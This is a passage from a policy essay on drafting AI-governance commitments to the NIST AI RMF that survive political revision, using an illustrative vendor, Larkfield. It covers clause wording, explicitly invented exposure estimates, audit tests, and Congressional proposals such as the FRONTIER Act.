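Nobody could tell from the old sentence what Larkfield tests, how often, or what happens when a model fails. The first item in the new clause specifies all three without relying on NIST. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the second rate is 75% of the first, which is below the 80% threshold, so the head of risk has to act. The 80% figure is invented, and a real company would need its lawyers and statisticians to choose one.

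"The latest NIST AI guidance" could mean the framework, the Playbook or the Generative AI Profile, so the second item names one numbered document instead. The saved copy matters because NIST may update its web pages.

The third item, the floor clause, needs to let the company drop a useless control, because a company that could never do so would probably start ignoring its own policy. A board committee makes that decision because the head of risk, whose budget pays for the test, has a reason to want the test dropped.

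The fourth item names a job and a deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, is a useful guide for this item. It would require large developers to describe what prompts them to update their safety frameworks and to review those frameworks at least once a year. A yearly review alone could leave a new edition unread for eleven months, so Larkfield counts its deadline from the day the edition is published. It allows 180 days so that it isn't in breach as soon as NIST adds something. The bill would also give developers at least 180 days' notice before any change to the size thresholds that decide which companies it covers.

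The bill and California's SB 53 both require a developer to publish its reasons within 30 days after a material change to its framework, but the old practice may be gone by then. Larkfield's fifth item puts the notice before the change, so that a bank can object or look for another vendor while the test is still running.

The sixth item gives the control a second source, which has to be independent of the first. STAR for AI and AIUC-1 wouldn't qualify, because both draw on the AI RMF. The credit law and the technical specification do, because only Congress can amend the law and the members of ISO and IEC control the specification. Neither source requires everything in Larkfield's first item, though, and the comparison by education depends on Larkfield's own wording.

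### Estimating exposure

Larkfield has 72 controls and can't give all of them this treatment at once, so a rough estimate can help it decide how much work to do. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that officials order a revision that removes content Larkfield relies on. The chance of going four years without such a revision is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one in that time is about 34%.

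Larkfield then counts the controls that depend on the standard alone, with no law, contract, second standard or department that needs the results to keep them going. Suppose there are six, including the log of electricity used in each training run and the record of staff backgrounds. Multiplying 34% by six gives an exposure of about 2.1 controls. If Larkfield finds another source of support for four of the six, the exposure drops to 0.7.

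| Invented yearly chance of a political revision | Chance over four years | Exposure with six unsupported controls | Exposure with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 34% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 59% | 3.5 | 1.2 |

The yearly figure of 10% is a guess because there is almost nothing to base it on. The AI RMF is less than four years old, and the White House has publicly told NIST to remove subjects from it once. The risk also varies from year to year, since a change of president makes a revision more likely. A figure of 10% would suit a standard that nobody has yet attacked, but it is probably much too low for the AI RMF at the moment, because NIST is already working on the edition that the White House asked for.

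The calculation also assumes that a revision would remove all six unsupported controls, which is pessimistic. If Larkfield thinks a typical revision would remove a third of them, it should divide the result by three.

Insurers have a similar difficulty with AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the technology changes too quickly for models based on past losses, and recommends that insurers also use tests of how a system performs now. Larkfield can likewise focus on the number it can check, which is how many of its controls are unsupported. Cutting that number from six to two reduces exposure by two-thirds, whichever row of the table is right.

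### What the stronger clause costs

A fixed edition becomes outdated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. A company that reads each new edition within 60 days can adopt what is useful, but this doesn't help until NIST publishes one.

The floor clause could do harm when a standard turns out to contain a security flaw. After NIST advised against Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator with a possible back door, vendors should have switched it off without waiting for a committee to meet. Security controls therefore need an exception, such as: "If the publisher withdraws a method or warns that it is insecure, staff stop using it immediately and record the decision within 30 days." The exception should cover only the method, so that a company that drops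 a weak cipher still has to encrypt the data.

Second sources add audit work. If an auditor needs two hours to check a control against one document, adding a second source for all 72 controls takes 144 more hours, while adding one for only the 12 most important takes 24. These figures are also invented. Most companies should start with those 12. They may recover some of the cost, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers use a customer's audit report to speed up their own review.

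Lawyers will probably object most to the liability. A customer could prove a breach of the new clause by showing that one quarterly comparison was missing, whereas it would be hard to sue Larkfield over "aligned with the latest NIST AI guidance". The written decisions are also a risk, because WilmerHale expects the new Congress to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas, and to look at how companies test their models before release. If Congress requested a signed decision to stop a bias test, handing it over would be awkward for Larkfield.

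These are good reasons to promise less, but not to promise vaguely. Larkfield could drop the comparison by education before it publishes the clause, or test twice a year. It could also put the full clause in contracts and a shorter, accurate sentence on its website, though outsiders could then check much less. If the lawyers won't accept any wording that a customer could enforce, the customer should know that before buying.

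### When an undated reference is better

For some subjects, the newest text is nearly always the safest one to follow. A company that tests its models against known attacks should use NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because criminals won't limit themselves to the attacks listed in 2023. For these subjects, which also include encryption and software patches, the company can write "the current edition" in its commitment and rely on the publisher to keep the text up to date.

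An undated reference also makes sense when a law rewards it. A company that wants the Texas defense has to keep up with the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, whatever its own policy cites. A firm with five employees may also have nobody to review new editions. If it names version 1.0 and never revisits that choice, its program could be worse in five years than one that followed NIST's updates.

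The combined wording "the current edition, and in any case no less than AI RMF 1.0 required" suits many controls that aren't about security methods. The company adopts any additions automatically and keeps the 1.0 requirements as a minimum. But it gives up the 180 days, so it should use this wording only where it trusts the publisher not to add something expensive.

### How to audit the commitment

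An auditor checking Larkfield's clause should ask for:

- every public claim that cites a standard, including earlier versions of the web pages
- the saved copy of each edition cited
- the current list of controls and the list from a year ago
- the log of decisions to add, change or drop a control
- the working records for a sample of controls
- a few customer contracts and completed questionnaires

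Auditors can easily forget to check last year's list. An auditor who sees only the current one can confirm that Larkfield does everything on it, but won't notice that four controls are missing.

| Test | What the auditor does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Crosses out the citation and asks an employee to carry out the control | The employee needs NIST's document to know what to do |
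| Edition | Compares the saved copy with the edition named in the policy | There is no copy, or different documents name different editions |
| Disappearance | Compares the two lists and looks for a decision on each missing or weaker control | A control went before anyone approved it |
| Operation | Checks a year of records, including at least one bad result | A quarter or a model is missing, or nobody acted on the result |
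| Rehearsal | Gives the named reviewer a mock new edition with several deletions | The reviewer misses a deletion or the deadline |
| Second source | Opens the second document and finds the matching provision | The provision covers only a policy, or comes from the first source |

The rehearsal is necessary because NIST hasn't published a revised AI RMF, so no company has a record of handling one. The auditor could cut Measure 2.11 from a copy of version 1.0, renumber what follows, and see whether Larkfield's head of risk finds the deletion within 60 days. A good mock edition would also add a subcategory, since reviewers looking for deletions may miss new duties.

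Auditors should spend more time on records than on questionnaires. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different questions and different people, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but it suggests that the people who price the risk are too easily reassured.

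An auditor can spot some warning signs before testing starts. A control's description may repeat NIST's wording exactly, which often means nobody has decided how to do the work. The decision log may be empty even though the list of controls has shrunk. All of last year's quarterly reviews may carry the same date. The named reviewer may have left in March and not been replaced.

Larkfield can pass with an imperfect record. Suppose the auditor samples 12 controls and finds complete records for 11. The twelfth is a bias comparison that Larkfield ran three weeks late, and the file contains a note from that month explaining why. Larkfield dropped two controls during the year, and for each the committee signed a decision and the company published its reasons before the work stopped. The head of risk found every change in the mock edition with ten days to spare. Larkfield should pass, with a comment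 about the late comparison. If the note were missing or had been written the week before the audit, the auditor should take a larger sample.

Larkfield could pass all six tests with a badly chosen threshold, because the tests check only whether it keeps its promise. The FRONTIER Act treats compliance and adequacy as separate questions. Large frontier developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with their own frameworks, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The very largest would also need a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The government would have to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete, a rule that ordinary audit firms could usefully apply to themselves.

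### What governments could do

Companies can protect their own promises, but a government could also make the standard harder to rewrite for political reasons.

The most direct way to make core content survive a revision is to put it in a statute. Congress has already told NIST to define fairness and bias, and it could also require the framework to include a method of testing for them. NIST could then reword Measure 2.11 but not remove it. The drawback is that statutes change more slowly than AI does. If Congress had written a test into law in 2023, the test might not have covered AI agents at all.

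Politics also affects what Congress asks of NIST. In June 2026, the House Science Committee considered a bill directing NIST to improve how it measures data centers' energy and water use, a subject close to the environmental subcategory that NIST may delete. Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, wanted to add the effects on surrounding communities. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), she said the majority threatened to pull the whole bill if she offered the amendment, and she didn't offer it. The committee's Republican chairman replied that he encouraged debate but no one should assume the committee would consider every amendment. The committee advanced the bill, so Congress may be asking NIST to do more on this subject while the White House asks it to do less.

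A second protection is to require notice and comment, the procedure that agencies follow for most binding regulations. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and explains its final decision. NIST did much of this voluntarily for AI RMF 1.0, so the requirement would add only modest work to a major revision. It would slow urgent corrections unless Congress included an exception for them, and large companies have more staff to write comments than small ones. A determined administration could still delete text despite objections, but companies would get months of warning and a written explanation.

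Keeping old editions online would cost very little. A customer who wanted to know what a vendor promised in 2024 could look it up on NIST's site instead of trusting the vendor's copy. People might follow an outdated or dangerous text by mistake, but a clear label on every page of a withdrawn edition would usually prevent that, which makes this the easiest of the four measures to support.

Insulating the standards body itself, for example by giving NIST's director a fixed term or requiring a bipartisan board to approve changes, is the hardest option to defend. Taxpayers fund NIST, and people who elect a president to change federal policy can reasonably expect agencies to carry out the change. The engineers who wrote the diversity provisions in the AI RMF were not elected. A board can also lose its members and stop working, as the Election Assistance Commission did, and after *Trump v. Slaughter*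 Congress may not be able to protect board members from dismissal.

Supporters of insulation can answer that Congress is elected too and may decide how much control to give the president. That argument is fair for the subjects Congress named in the 2020 law but much weaker for workforce diversity. Notice-and-comment rules and a public archive seem better than insulation, because they leave elected officials in charge and make them explain what they do.

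### Proposals in Congress

Two House bills would give a firmer legal basis to NIST's work on AI or to rules for frontier developers, but neither would restrict how NIST revises the AI RMF.

The first would put NIST's center for testing frontier models into statute. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026. A president could no longer close the center by order, but the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would still let the commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, appoint its director. The center could not make rules. Its publications would go through NIST's internal review to the extent the director found practicable and appropriate, and the director could decide whether to publish an evaluation. The section would expire after five years, so Congress would have to renew it during the next presidential term.

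Money is another way to control an agency. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for the center, while Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, Roll Call reported. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately, so a later majority could keep the center in law but leave it with hardly any staff. The draft is also inconsistent about the center's name, which is "for AI Security and Innovation" in the main text and "for AI Standards and Innovation" in the table of contents. The administration now uses a third name, CAISSI.

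The second bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five co-sponsors, two Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two committees that day. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks through notice and comment, and review them every year. The bill's main duties would apply to developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

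The bill would make minimum requirements binding, but it has no floor clause. A later under secretary, who is appointed by the commerce secretary, could lower those requirements through the same procedure. The under secretary could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers. Officials could therefore exempt companies but not extend the law to smaller ones, even if cheaper training methods let a small developer build a dangerous model.

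Under the bill, states would have little room to make up for a weaker federal rule. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, says it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It names the California and New York laws and one from Illinois as targets. One set of rules would be simpler for developers than three, but a single political revision in Washington could then weaken the duties everywhere.

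In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other advocacy groups asked for the opposite arrangement: binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Letting states exceed the minimum would offer some protection against political revision, since a state could keep a rule that Washington dropped. But the groups didn't ask for limits on how a later administration could change the federal standards. Such a change would matter far more than an edit to the AI RMF, because companies would have to obey the standards.

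Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In September, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported on a draft House bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, and on a plan by the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee to address catastrophic risks. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, started an AI safety caucus on November 19 (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

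Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how CAISI's mission has changed since it was the US AI Safety Institute, and whether changes in its leadership and staff have made it less independent.
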